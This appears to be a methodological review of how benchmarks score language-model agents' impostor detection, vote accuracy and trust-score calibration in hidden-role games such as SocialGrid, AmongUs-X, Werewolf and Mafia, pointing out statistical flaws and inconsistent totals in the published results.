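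Dividing hits above chance by all opportunities gives a single detection score. The witness contributes 1 − 1/3 = 0.67 hits above chance, and the other four contribute nothing on average whether they guess or skip. Both groups score 0.67 ÷ 5, or 13 points. The score does not measure whether skipping was wise, but neither skipping nor random guessing raises it on average.

Skips can also change the chance level by changing when agents vote. The reward function SocialGrid provides for training gives a crewmate 3 points for voting for an impostor, deducts 2 for voting for another crewmate and gives 0.05 for skipping. If these were the only rewards, an agent should vote for a player only when it is at least 41% sure that the player is an impostor. An agent with no evidence would therefore skip when the chance level was 33% or 40% and guess when it reached 50%, which would give it a detection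 accuracy of 50%. The agents in the league were not trained with these rewards, but any agent that becomes more willing to vote as the game gets more dangerous would raise its detection accuracy in the same way.

Shindo and colleagues analysed 64,184 votes, all of them for players, and do not report how many times crewmates skipped, so we can't tell whether models with similar accuracy were equally willing to vote. Skip rates can vary even within one game, as they did in Mirakhor's test of the debate protocol.

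A similar choice arises when researchers ask agents to name roles. *MafiaScope* (2026), which presents a tool for inspecting agents' reasoning in Mafia, lets them answer "Unknown" and counts that as a failure to identify a mafia player. In 30 games with DeepSeek agents, 91.6% of the role guesses in the opening round were "Unknown", and the agents identified 1.5% of the mafia players they assessed. In the second round, for which 20 games had reports, they identified 62.5%. The 1.5% mostly reflects the agents' unwillingness to guess without evidence, which would have been hidden if "Unknown" had been left out.

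### Votes from the same game

Votes in one game are not independent evidence of a model's ability. The crewmates hear the same speeches and may have seen the same events. They usually run on the same model, so they tend to make the same mistakes. In SocialGrid, the program always takes the model's most likely output, which removes the random variation between agents that get similar prompts. Votes also happen every 200 steps, so an agent that wrongly suspects a player early on can repeat its mistake many times.

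He and colleagues describe an extreme case in Insider, a word-guessing game in which one player secretly knows the word and steers the others towards it. The smallest of their ten models, Qwen3-1.7B, cast 75% of its votes for the insider, while chance was 25% and no other model did better than 48%. The Qwen3-1.7B players asked such poor questions that the insider usually had to name the word itself, which revealed its role. One player then accused the insider and the others copied the accusation word for word, so most of the correct votes required no judgment.

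GPT-5-mini, by contrast, cast only 27% of its votes for the insider. Its players found the word together, so a correct guess didn't help identify who had known it from the start. Detection accuracy depends on how much evidence the game produces, and in this game the crewmates produced less evidence when they played better.

Correlation between votes in the same game makes results less certain than they would be with the same number of independent votes. If each game contains *m* votes and the correlation between any two of them is *ρ*, correlation multiplies the variance of the average by about 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. SocialGrid's league had 952 scored games. If these produced all 64,184 votes, each game had about 67. With an illustrative correlation of 0.2, the variance would be about 14 times as large, and the votes would give about as much precision as 4,500 independent ones. The 95% margin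 of error around an accuracy of 40% would grow from 0.4 to 1.4 percentage points.

That is still small for the whole league, but each of the 30 pairings of different models had only about 32 games across two maps. Shindo and colleagues report detection accuracy without margins of error, so small differences between models are hard to judge.

The usual solution is to resample whole games. A researcher draws as many games as there are in the data, allowing repeats, and calculates accuracy and the chance level for that sample. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences between accuracy and chance form an interval that accounts for correlation within games. Mirakhor resamples game-meeting pairs when estimating how metrics correlate with ratings. This keeps agents in the same meeting together but treats meetings in the same game as independent, even though each later meeting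 depends on who survived the earlier ones.

He and colleagues calculate Wilson intervals, a standard method for proportions, from individual votes. GPT-5-mini's 77% in Werewolf comes from 151 votes, which gives an interval of roughly 70% to 83%. But those votes come from only 27 games. In the worst case, where each game counts as only one independent vote, the interval is about 58% to 89%, still far above the chance level of 39%. Some smaller advantages would not be distinguishable from chance under this assumption. Gemma3-27B and Qwen3-32B each voted for the spy 51% of the time in Spyfall, where the chance level is 36–39%, and the interval would be about 33% to 69%.

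### SocialGrid's voting results

Shindo and colleagues tested six open-weight models: Phi-4-reasoning (14 billion parameters), Gemma 3 (27 billion), Qwen3 (30 billion), Llama 3.1 (70 billion), a version of DeepSeek-R1 (70 billion) and GPT-OSS (120 billion). Each model's crewmates played against every model's impostors, including their own, for a total of 36 pairings. All the games used the Planning Oracle.

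Detection accuracy averaged 29.9% over the 36 pairings, below both the fixed chance level of 33% and the estimate of 36%. Llama 3.1 was the best detector at 32%, and Gemma 3 was the worst at 26%. Models were slightly less accurate against their own impostors (28%) than against those of other models (30%).

Accuracy did not rise steadily with model size. The best detector was a 70-billion-parameter model, but the worst was almost twice as large as the smallest. Shindo and colleagues conclude that scale does not help models detect impostors. Six models are too few to establish this, especially because they come from different developers and differ in much more than size. A stronger test would compare several sizes of one model family, with intervals calculated over games.

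Shindo and colleagues also varied the number of rooms from 4 to 16. As the map grew, performance on tasks and planning fell from 0.46 to 0.30, while voting accuracy stayed near 33%. They take this as confirmation that navigation problems do not cause the failure to detect impostors. However, voting accuracy was already at chance, so it had little room to fall. We would also expect this result if agents saw too little to identify an impostor on any of the maps. An agent sees only four tiles in each direction, so even in a four-room map it will miss most of what the others do. A researcher could tell these explanations apart by marking which votes came from crewmates that had seen something incriminating and calculating accuracy for those votes alone.

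### The reasons agents gave

Shindo and colleagues sorted the 64,184 crewmate votes by searching the agents' reasoning for text patterns. For example, "no evidence" marks scarce evidence, "stationary" marks a weak cue, and "kill", "vent" and "saw" are supposed to mark strong evidence. Separately, they identified votes by crewmates who gave at least one impostor a trust score of 0.7 or more.

| Type of vote | Share of crewmate votes | Detection accuracy |
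|---|---|---|
| Scarce evidence | 15.7% | 32.8% |
| Weak cues | 62.8% | 43.9% |
| Strong evidence | 12.5% | 48.2% |
| Other reasoning | 9.0% | 31.5% |
| High trust in an impostor | 46.7% | 33.4% |

The first four rows add up to 100%, so the program apparently put each vote in only one of them. But a vote explained with "there is no evidence, but player 2 moved erratically" would match two groups, and its row would depend on the program's rule for choosing between them. The last row overlaps with the others because it uses a different kind of data. The 15.7%, 62.8% and 46.7% are therefore not three separate causes of failure, since they add up to 125%.

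The strong-evidence category can also include votes that cite weak evdience or none. "Saw" matches "I saw player 4 doing a task", and "kill" matches "nobody saw a kill". SocialGrid's list of actions doesn't include using vents, so "vent" must come either from agents that assumed the rules of Among Us or from longer words such as "prevent". "Kill" appeared in 1.7% of votes and "vent" in 0.8%, so most of the 12.5% probably matched "saw" or something similar. A crewmate that saw a kill and recognised the killer should be right every time, so the category's 48.2% accuracy suggests that many of its votes were not based on such a sighting.

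In their list of findings, Shindo and colleagues give different figures for the same category, 12.8% of votes and 54.6% accuracy. In both versions, votes that cited concrete events were more accurate than votes by agents that admitted to having no evidence. We would expect this if agents made some use of what they saw, and it suggests that the scarcity of useful sightings is part of the problem.

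Crewmates that place high trust in an impostor vote less accurately, but this is partly true by definition. Researchers find these votes by using the true roles to select crewmates that have already misjudged someone. The selection also includes any agent that trusts every player at 0.7, which is close to the correct starting value of two thirds, even if no particular player has deceived it. The 46.7% figure is therefore a poor measure of how often impostors' cooperative behaviour fooled crewmates.

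### Totals that do not agree

The accuracy figures in the failure analysis are hard to reconcile with the headline result. The lowest accuracy for any category in the table is 31.5%, so the average across categories can't be 29.9%. Shindo and colleagues give four different overall accuracies without explaining why they differ.

| Where the figure appears | Overall detection accuracy |
|---|---|
| Main text, average of 36 pairings | 29.9% |
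| Table of reasoning categories, overall row | 40.2% |
| Appendix text on high trust in impostors | 43.1% |
| Table of accuracy by keyword | about 12.6% (implied) |

Even the category table is internally inconsistent. Weighting each category's accuracy by its number of votes gives 41.6%, not 40.2%. The keyword table has no overall figure, but it lists accuracy as 12.4% for votes that mention "erratic" and 12.9% for the rest, so the overall accuracy must lie between them, at about a third of the chance level. The table's percentages suggest that it may cover only part of the data, but a smaller sample would not explain such low accuracy.

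Different ways of averaging might explain a small part of the gap between 29.9% and the figures above 40%. The formula computes accuracy separately for each agent, so crewmates that die early, when the chance level is low, count as much as those that survive to vote many times. In the three-meeting example, averaging over agents instead of votes lowers the expected accuracy of random voters from 39.7% to 38.7%, a difference of one percentage point compared with a gap of more than ten.

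Another possibility is that the headline figure includes impostors' votes. If 43.1% of the 64,184 crewmate votes were correct, crewmates cast about 27,660 correct votes. Impostors cast another 28,158 votes, none of them for an impostor. Dividing 27,660 by all 92,342 votes gives 30.0%, almost exactly the headline 29.9%. This may be a coincidence, because the headline figure is an average over pairings and its definition covers only crewmates. Recomputing the figure from the released logs would settle the question.

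The answer matters because it determines whether the models did better or worse than chance. If their accuracy was 29.9%, they did worse than random voters, who would be right an estimated 36% of the time. If it was 43.1%, they did about seven points better than chance, so they had some ability to find impostors, although they were still wrong more often than right. "Near chance" is a fair description of the headline figure, but the published data do not establish that the agents had no skill.

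None of the totals reaches 50% in any version, so crewmates in SocialGrid were not reliable at identifying impostors. The comparison between the six models may hold in every version too, since adding impostors' votes would lower all their scores by similar proportions. The claim that weak cues harm accuracy is less secure. In the category table, votes based on these cues were more accurate than average, but in the keyword table, accuracy was slightly lower when words such as "erratic" and "stationary" appeared.

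### Votes by other and newer models

The models in SocialGrid's league date from 2025 or earlier. Shindo and colleagues also ran GPT-OSS with low reasoning effort, and DeepSeek and Qwen with reasoning turned off. The results are therefore a weak guide to what the same models could do with more reasoning, and an even weaker guide to what models can do at the end of 2026.

Mirakhor tested newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro, but reports their beliefs and win rates, not the share of their individual votes that named an impostor. He and colleagues do report votes for ten models, most of them open and none newer than SocialGrid's. Their Werewolf results are below, with accuracy on the first and second days of the game in the last two columns.

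| Model | Votes | Detection accuracy | Chance level | Day 1 | Day 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 151 | 77% | 39% | 73% | 86% |
| GPT-4o | 149 | 76% | 41% | 72% | 85% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 149 | 67% | 42% | 67% | 68% |
| Gemma3-27B | 147 | 65% | 41% | 60% | 74% |
| Qwen3-32B | 137 | 63% | 40% | 59% | 74% |
| Gemma3-12B | 160 | 59% | 40% | 55% | 62% |
| Gemma3-4B | 137 | 36% | 42% | 42% | 16% |
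| Qwen3-4B | 119 | 37% | 43% | 45% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 120 | 35% | 43% | 38% | 33% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 125 | 16% | 43% | 20% | 5% |

Six of the models were clearly better than chance, and the four with at most 4 billion parameters were not. Within the Gemma 3 family, accuracy rose with model size, from 36% to 59% to 65%. This shows that SocialGrid's finding about size does not apply to all sizes or games. The two results do not directly contradict each other, because every model in SocialGrid's league had at least 14 billion parameters.

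The better models also improved on the second day, when they could use the seer's inspections and the earlier votes. Most of the smallest models got much worse. Their second-day figures are based on only 19 to 25 votes each, and some of those votes may have been for dead players, which are scored as wrong. Qwen3-1.7B's 16% is so far below chance that it may reflect failure to follow the state of the game as much as poor judgment of the other players.

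A good result in one game did not guarantee a good result in another. He et al. tested ten models in six hidden-role games, and all but GPT-4o failed to show a reliable advantage over chance in at least one game. GPT-5-mini voted for an opponent 99% of the time in Undercover, a word game similar to Fu's, and 82% of the time in Chameleon, but was at chance in Insider.

Gemma3-27B appears in both benchmarks, so its results can be compared more directly. It was the worst detector in SocialGrid, at 26%, but voted for a werewolf 65% of the time in the games by He and colleagues, 24 points above chance. Its low score in SocialGrid therefore does not show that it is generally unable to identify impostors. In Werewolf it can use speeches and a seer's reports, while in SocialGrid it mainly has glimpses of other players' movements.

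He and colleagues tested how much the speeches matter by replaying 270 Werewolf deals without discussion. The seer still voted for a werewolf 60% of the time, but accuracy among the other villagers fell from 53% to 40%, close to the 41% expected from random votes. On the first day, an ordinary villager in these silent games knows only who has died.

Removing discussion also removes the reasoning that a model writes while preparing its speech, which might improve its vote. He and colleagues therefore tested a third version of the game that replaced each speech with private reasoning. The werewolves won 56% of games with discussion, 73% without it and 69% with private reasoning. Most of the villagers' advantage from discussion therefore came from hearing what the other players said.

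## Collecting trust scores and testing their calibration

A vote shows only whom an agent suspects most. Trust scores show how strongly it suspects every other player, so one meeting of seven players yields six judgments per agent instead of one. Researchers have obtained such judgments by interpreting what agents say, asking them for numbers, and reading probabilities from the model's output.

### Coding trust from speech

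In their early Werewolf study, Xu and colleagues recorded trust in a seven-by-seven table, entering a 1 when something player *i* said showed trust in player *j*. They redrew the table as the game went on and marked where trust had formed or dissolved. In the two five-day games they show, trust grew over time, and it was more often mutual in the game where agents had advice from 20 earlier games.

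This method doesn't interrupt play, and it would work equally well on transcripts of human games. But an empty cell can mean that *i* distrusts *j* or that *i* has not mentioned *j*, and a 1 does not show how strong the trust is. A werewolf that praises a villager appears to trust that villager, although it already knows everyone's side. The table therefore records the trust players display, which may differ from what they believe.

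### Asking for a number

In SocialGrid, Shindo and colleagues prompt the model for its vote and then its trust scores in the same reply. A model that answers in this order has already chosen a target when it gives its trust scores, so the scores may partly serve to justify the vote.

In AmongUs-X, Mirakhor asks the agent before and after each discussion how likely each other player is to be an impostor and, separately, how likely the agent is to vote for each of them or skip. In *MafiaScope*, agents instead guess each player's role and rate their confidence from 0 to 100.

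If an agent knows that two impostors are alive, its suspicion scores for the other players should add up to 2. Mirakhor doesn't require this, so an agent can answer 0.5 for each of the six other players, which gives a total of 3. Researchers can check the total without knowing anyone's role, so it is an easy first test of whether the scores can be treated as probabilities.

Some replies contain no usable number. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which tests models' confidence on four-option multiple-choice questions, counts refusals and unreadable replies as random guesses with 25% confidence. Leaving them out would make models that refuse mainly when a question is hard look better than they are. The equivalent in a hidden-role game would be to replace a missing suspicion score with the base rate.

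A stated trust score may also differ from the belief the model would otherwise act on. Mirakhor treats it as the belief an agent is willing to communicate, which may reflect hedging or self-presentation. For instance, an impostor might keep up its cover story even when only the researcher will read the answer. A crewmate might give scores near the middle of the scale because its training discourages accusations without proof. Calibration tests should in any case use only crewmates' scores, just as detection accuracy uses only their votes.

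Trust scores also vary randomly when the program samples the model's replies, as AmongUs-X does. The same agent may answer the same question with 0.3 once and 0.6 the next time. Averaging several answers would reduce this noise. SocialGrid avoids it by always taking the model's most likely output, but that output doesn't show how close the model was to giving a different number.

### Reading the probability of "Yes"

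Before a language model writes a word, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of one. Mirakhor uses this to get a second measure of suspicion. The program asks "Is *j* the Impostor?" about each living player and calculates:

suspicion of *j* = P(Yes) ÷ (P(Yes) + P(No))

If a model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.30 and "No" 0.50, its suspicion is 0.30 ÷ (0.30 + 0.50), or 0.375. The program adds up the probabilities of variants such as "yes" and "Y" if they are among the 20 most likely tokens. Mirakhor measures this at the same two points in each meeting as the stated numbers, but only for the 11 models with openly available weights, because the companies behind the other ten do not return token probabilities.

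Mirakhor considers the result closer to the model's internal belief than a number the model states, because the model doesn't have to choose how to present itself. The result is still the probability of a word in reply to a particular question, so it depends on the question's wording. "The Impostor" suggests that there is only one, which is wrong in half of the line-ups. A model that is sure that two players are impostors might reasonably give a lower probability to either of them being *the* impostor. The models derived from DeepSeek-R1 also answer without their usual reasoning, so their probabilities reflect an immediate reaction to the transcript.

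### The Brier score

A trust score is rarely simply right or wrong, so researchers need a measure of how far it was from the truth. The usual one is the Brier score. *Instrumenting Failure* (2026), which scores language-model agents at each decision in games with hidden information, cites a 1950 paper by Glenn Brier in a weather journal. If *s* is the stated suspicion and *y* is 1 for an impostor and 0 for a crewmate, then:

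Brier score = average of (*s* − *y*)²

A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst. A suspicion of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the player is an impostor and 0.64 if the player is a crewmate, so the formula penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Shindo and colleagues apply this formula to one minus the trust score, and Mirakhor's "detection accuracy" is the same quantity.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that an agent gets the best expected score by stating what it really believes. Suppose the probability that a player is an impostor is *q*, and the agent states *s*. Its expected score is:

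*q*(1 − *s*)² + (1 − *q*)*s*² = (*s* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The agent can't change the second term, and the first is smallest when *s* equals *q*. This gives an agent a reason to be honest only if it is trying to get a good score, but the agents in these games are trying to win and usually don't know that anyone will score their beliefs.

The formula can also be used to compare different kinds of guessing. If two of the six other players are impostors, *q* is one third for an agent that knows only those numbers.

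| Forecast for two impostors among six others | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|
| 1 for two players picked at random, 0 for the rest | 0.444 |
| a random number between 0 and 1 for each player | 0.333 |
| 0 for everyone | 0.333 |
| 0.5 for everyone | 0.250 |
| the base rate, one third, for everyone | 0.222 |

For the base-rate forecast, the first term is zero, so the expected score is 1/3 × 2/3, or 0.222. Always answering 0.5 adds (1/2 − 1/3)², or 0.028. For uniformly random numbers, the average squared distance from either end of the scale is 1/3, so the expected score is 0.333 whatever the players' roles. The *ConfidenceBench* baseline uses the same formula as the base-rate forecast. Always stating 25% confidence in a random choice among four answers gives 1/4 × 3/4, or 0.1875.

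### Calibration, discrimination and skill

Researchers often summarise calibration as expected calibration error. They sort the forecasts into bins, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2. For each bin, they find the gap between the average stated probability and the share of players who were impostors. If the average stated probability in a bin is 0.75 and 55% of the players in it were impostors, the gap is 0.20. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, with each bin weighted by its number of forecasts.

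A simple measure of discrimination is the average suspicion of impostors minus the average suspicion of crewmates. Agarwal and colleagues use ROC curves, which show how many true and false alarms each threshold produces. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 means no discrimination and 1 means perfect separation. In their Werewolf games, the positive cases are deceptive statements. These are relatively rare, so Agarwal and colleagues also plot precision (the share of alarms that are correct) against the share of deceptive statements caught.

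The Brier skill score compares a set of forecasts with a reference forecast:

Brier skill score = 1 − (Brier score ÷ Brier score of the reference)

With the base rate as the reference, a score of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than knowing only how many players are impostors, and a negative score is worse than that. The table shows these measures for five imaginary crewmates, each playing with two impostors and four other crewmates.

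| Crewmate's method | Average suspicion of impostors | Average suspicion of crewmates | Expected calibration error | Brier score | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| always states the base rate | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.222 | 0 |
| always states 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.250 | −0.13 |
| states random numbers | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.333 | −0.50 |
| states 0.6 for impostors, 0.4 for crewmates | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.160 | 0.28 |
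| clears three crewmates, states 0.67 for the other three players | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0 | 0.111 | 0.50 |

The crewmate that always states the base rate is perfectly calibrated, but its scores are useless for finding impostors. The crewmate that states 0.6 or 0.4 has the worst calibration in the table but would find an impostor every time. The last crewmate has narrowed its search to three suspects and states 0.67 because it doesn't know which one is innocent. It is as well calibrated as the first crewmate, and its scores are more informative.

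Studies often treat a low Brier score as a sign of good calibration. Agarwal and colleagues, Shindo and colleagues and *ConfidenceBench* all describe it as a measure of calibration, but the 0.6-or-0.4 crewmate has a better Brier score than the perfectly calibrated one in the first row. The score combines both qualities:

Brier score = calibration loss − discrimination gain + uncertainty

The calibration loss is the average squared gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. The discrimination gain is the average squared gap between those frequencies and the base rate, and the uncertainty is the score from always forecasting the base rate. The total score alone doesn't distinguish an agent with poor discrimination from one with good discrimination whose probabilities are too extreme.

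### SocialGrid's trust scores

Shindo and colleagues plot trust Brier scores for crewmates facing GPT-OSS impostors. Most of the crewmate models score close to 0.33, the random baseline in the plot, and they conclude that trust assessment is barely better than random. The baseline is correct for uniformly random trust scores. It equals the starting chance level for votes only by coincidence, since the two figures measure different things.

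Random numbers are a very weak baseline. An agent with no information about the game could answer 0.5 for every player at every vote, get a Brier score of 0.25, and beat most of these models. Its score would stay the same as players die, because an answer of 0.5 scores 0.25 whether the player is an impostor or a crewmate. Relative to the starting base rate, a Brier score of 0.33 is a skill score of about −0.5.

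A score of 0.33 requires confident mistakes. If the models had no discrimination, poor calibration would have to account for the difference between 0.33 and the uncertainty of 0.222, which is about 0.11. The square root of that is about 0.33, so stated suspicions would typically differ from the observed frequencies by about 33 percentage points. Any discrimination would make this gap larger. Deaths raise the uncertainty to as much as 0.25, which would reduce the minimum gap to about 28 points.

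Across the whole league, crewmates gave impostors an average trust score of 0.532, and 32.8% of these scores were at least 0.7. The average is below the two thirds that an agent should start with, which might reflect some ability to recognise impostors or, equally, a tendency to answer near 0.5 for everyone. The average trust in crewmates would show which, but Shindo and colleagues do not report it alongside the figure for impostors.

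The paper's figures give weak evidence that some agents trusted everyone. Crewmates gave a score of at least 0.7 to one or both impostors in 46.7% of votes. If both impostors were alive at every vote, crewmates must have given high scores to both in about 19% of votes (2 × 32.8 − 46.7). If they had judged the two impostors independently, that share would be only about 11%. Agents that trusted one impostor thus tended to trust the other too, as we would expect if they gave similar scores to all the players.

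Shindo and colleagues found that changing the size of the map or the number of rooms had little effect on trust Brier scores, with or without navigation help. This is consistent with their results for votes, and the evidence has the same weakness.

### Confidence in Mafia and Werewolf

*MafiaScope* provides a clear example of overconfidence. In its 30 games between DeepSeek agents, players outside the mafia made 722 role assessments with a stated confidence of 80 to 100. Their confidence averaged 89.6%, but only 61.4% of the assessments were right, a gap of 28 percentage points. Some of the assessments that got the role wrong may still have put the player on the correct side. The 722 assessments are also far from independent, because they come from only 22 of the games.

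The agents also overestimated how often others suspected them. *MafiaScope* compared 5,301 predictions of whether another player suspected the agent with what that player reported at the same step. Agents predicted suspicion in 21% of cases, but the other player reported it in only 8%. Predictions like these test theory of mind more directly than ordinary trust scores do.

Gao and colleagues' program for tracking role probabilities had an average Brier score of 0.160 in nine-player Werewolf. A villager that always stated the starting base rate, three werewolves among eight others, would score 0.234, so the program appears to have a skill score of about 0.32. But the average includes decisions by werewolves, who know their teammates without having to infer them. If werewolves made a third of the decisions and had perfect scores, the average for everyone else would be 0.24, slightly worse than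 the base-rate forecast.

Gao and colleagues warn that this mixture inflates their figures, and another version of their experiment suggests that the effect is large. Average suspicion of werewolves was 0.356 higher than that of other players when both sides received the estimates, but only 0.043 higher when just the villagers' side did. The top suspect was a werewolf 68.6% of the time in the first version and 49.3% in the second, compared with 37.5% for a random choice at the start of the game. The games themselves also differed between the versions, so the mixture may not explain the whole drop.

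### AmongUs-X's calibration in cross-play

Mirakhor tests the calibration of crewmates' beliefs after discussion, using 15 equal-width bins. The cross-play data cover 20 of the 21 models because GPT-5.4 was too expensive. The expected calibration error of stated numbers ranges from 0.005 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.018 for GPT-5.4 Mini with reasoning. For token probabilities, it ranges from 0.009 to 0.021. Mirakhor compares these errors with a constant predictor's error of about 0.022 and concludes that agents report their beliefs faithfully, without hedging or flattery.

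A constant predictor that always states the base rate has a calibration error of zero. An error of 0.022 instead matches a predictor that always answers 0 when 2.2% of the players are impostors. Mirakhor lists this base rate for many of the models, and the highest for any model is 6.2%.

Such low base rates are impossible under the game's rules. While the game continues, a crewmate judging the other living players always faces at least one impostor among at most five others, or two among at most six, so the base rate is never below 20%.

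The number of predictions is also far too high. In self-play, the 11 open-weight models made 78,838 predictions in 1,320 games, or about 60 per game. The cross-play data contain 4,235,671 predictions from 6,798 games, or about 623 per game. Making 623 predictions would take an average of 27 meetings per game even if nobody died, and the games last at most 20 to 40 turns.

The excess comes from predictions about non-impostors, which rise from about 42 per game in self-play to about 608 in cross-play. Predictions about impostors change little, from about 17 to about 15. The simplest explanation is that the cross-play data contain hundreds of extra entries per game in which the target is marked as a non-impostor and the suspicion is 0 or close to it. These entries add almost nothing to the total error but greatly increase the number of predictions it is divided by.

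If this explanation is right, we can estimate the real errors by multiplying the published ones by 623 ÷ 60, or about 10.4. The calibration error for stated numbers across all the models would rise from 0.009 to 0.09, close to the 0.106 that Mirakhor reports for self-play. The average Brier score would rise from 0.016 to 0.17. Elsewhere, Mirakhor gives Brier scores of 0.190 and 0.192 for the same cross-play games, which are hard to reconcile with 0.016 but fairly close to 0.17. The explanation fits token probabilities less well, since their error would rise to about 0.13, half the self-play figure.

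Only the original logs can show what happened. Until someone checks them, the cross-play results are weak evidence that the models are well calibrated.

### Calibration in self-play

The self-play data have plausible base rates, mostly between 0.27 and 0.31 for individual models, and much larger errors. According to Mirakhor's text, each model's stated numbers have an expected calibration error between 0.05 and 0.11, but the plots for individual models show errors from 0.017 to 0.182.

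| Model | Predictions | Expected calibration error | Detection skill (1 − Brier score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 3,476 | 0.017 | 0.845 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2,768 | 0.053 | 0.857 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3,852 | 0.053 | 0.824 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 5,760 | 0.062 | 0.854 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3,378 | 0.129 | 0.836 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 8,896 | 0.156 | 0.777 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 10,648 | 0.164 | 0.761 |
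| Llama 3.1 8B | 9,376 | 0.182 | 0.786 |

Mirakhor attributes the larger errors to small samples. Small samples do inflate calibration error, because the frequency in a bin with few predictions can differ greatly from the stated probability by chance. But with 6,000 independent predictions spread evenly over 15 bins, chance would produce an error of only about 0.02. Correlation between predictions from the same game would increase that figure, but it would not explain why the models with the most predictions have some of the largest errors. With all the models combined, the error is still 0.106 for stated numbers and 0.273 for token probabilities.

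The table also separates calibration from discrimination, which a Brier score combines. Mirakhor calls Gemma the "calibration leader" because two of its models have Brier scores of 0.146, among the lowest in self-play. GPT-5.4 Mini has a slightly worse Brier score, 0.155, but its calibration error is less than a third of theirs. Gemma's lower Brier scores must therefore come from better discrimination.

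Calibration matters more at the bottom of the ranking. The three models with the lowest detection skill also have the three largest calibration errors, which conflicts with Mirakhor's conclusion that miscalibration does not explain the differences between models. Replacing each probability that Llama 3.1 8B stated with the observed frequency at that probability would improve its Brier score of 0.214 by at least 0.03, nearly half of its gap to Claude Sonnet 4.6.

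### Do stated numbers and token probabilities agree?

Mirakhor reports that the two measures agree on which player an agent suspects most, but their values are distributed differently. Models tend to state numbers at or near 0 and 1, while the token measure gives more values between 0.2 and 0.5. Mirakhor attributes this to training on human feedback, which makes models state decisive numbers even when the underlying probabilities are smoother.

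The two measures have a correlation of 0.337 across the 78,838 self-play predictions that have both, so each explains only about 11% of the variation in the other. The stated suspicion is also 0.084 higher on average. If both measured the same belief well, we would expect them to agree much more closely.

The two measures' similar calibration errors in cross-play do not show that they agree on individual players. One could give Alice a high suspicion score and Bob a low one, while the other did the reverse, with the same overall error. Mirakhor's correlations between models' ratings and their social skills change by at most 0.04 when calculated from token probabilities, which suggests that averages over many games depend less on the choice of measure.

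In self-play, the token probabilities are less trustworthy than the stated numbers. Their calibration error ranges from 0.204 to 0.421 across models, while an agent that always answered "No" with complete certainty would have an error of about 0.29. These results make it difficult to treat token probabilities as the true belief and stated numbers as a distorted version of it. A useful check would be to change "Is *j* the Impostor?" to "Is *j* an impostor?" and measure how much the probabilities move.

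### Is detection solved?

Mirakhor concludes from the self-play games that "detection is solved but deception is not". With one impostor, average detection skill across the 21 models is 0.871 with four crewmates and 0.883 with five. With two impostors, it is 0.749 with four crewmates and 0.776 with five. Mirakhor calls the fall from about 0.87 to 0.75 modest.

These scores look high partly because one minus a Brier score is high even for a forecast that only repeats the base rate. Mirakhor does not report skill scores relative to the base rate, but the published averages are enough to calculate them. The fourth column below uses the base rate at the start of the game, and the last column uses the rate after one crewmate has died.

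| Crewmates and impostors | Models' Brier score | Brier score of base-rate forecast at the start | Skill score at starting base rate | Skill score after one death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 1 | 0.129 | 0.188 | 0.31 | 0.42 |
| 5 and 1 | 0.117 | 0.160 | 0.27 | 0.38 |
| 4 and 2 | 0.251 | 0.240 | −0.05 | 0.00 |
| 5 and 2 | 0.224 | 0.222 | −0.01 | 0.07 |

With one impostor, the models' beliefs are clearly better than the base rate, though far from perfect. With two, the average model does about as well as an agent that knows how many players hold each role but ignores everything that happens in the game. This drop, which Mirakhor calls modest, removes almost all of the models' advantage over that agent.

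The exact values are uncertain because the base rate, like the chance level for votes, changes during a game. A precise calculation would base it on the players alive at each meeting and would separate beliefs recorded before discussion from those recorded after. It is unclear from Mirakhor's summary table which beliefs it uses. If it includes both, skill after discussion is probably higher than these figures, though part of any improvement would come from the scaffold's lie labels.

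Individual models differ from the average. If all four line-ups count equally, the base-rate forecast has an average Brier score of 0.202. Relative to that forecast, Claude Sonnet 4.6 has a skill score of about 0.29 over the whole benchmark and Llama 3.2 3B about −0.18. Even the best detector therefore removes less than a third of the error in a forecast based only on the line-up.

In games with two impostors, the models can tell impostors from crewmates to some extent, but calibration error offsets this gain and leaves their skill score near zero. The open-weight models' stated numbers have a calibration error of 0.174 with four crewmates and two impostors and 0.145 with five and two, compared with 0.094 and 0.071 in the games with one impostor. The two-impostor errors add at least 0.02 to 0.03 to the Brier score. Since the total is still close to the base-rate forecast's score, the models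 must gain a similar amount by telling impostors from crewmates.

Researchers could recover some of this information by recalibrating the scores. They would use one set of games to find how often players with a stated suspicion of, say, 0.8 are impostors, and substitute that frequency for 0.8 in a separate set of games. If the open-weight models are typical, recalibration would raise the average skill score in games with two impostors from about zero to at least 0.05 to 0.10. The models would then do better than the base-rate forecast, but most of the uncertainty about who the impostors are would remain.

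## Measuring how trust changes and whether votes follow it

Calibration and discrimination describe an agent's trust scores at one moment. A crewmate also has to revise its scores as evidence arrives and use them when it votes. Good scores at the last meeting may come from careful revision or a lucky first guess, and they are useless if the agent votes for someone other than the player it trusts least.

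### Trust volatility

The simplest measure of revision is trust volatility, which is how much a trust score changes on average, up or down, from one vote to the next. If an agent gives a player scores of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.6 at three successive votes, the changes are 0.2 and 0.1, so its volatility for that player is 0.15. Shindo and colleagues calculate this for every pair of players in SocialGrid and average the results for each voter. They label lower values as better and describe values around 0.33 as unstable.

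An agent that gives everyone two thirds at every vote has a volatility of zero but never learns anything, so a low value is not good in itself. A perfect detective might also start at two thirds for all six other players but identify both impostors by the second vote. Its trust would fall by 0.67 for each impostor and rise by 0.33 for each crewmate, giving a volatility of 0.44, which SocialGrid's labelling would count as worse than 0.33. If it spread the same changes evenly over five votes, its volatility would be 0.11. The measure therefore depends on how often the game collects scores as well as on how the agent reasons.

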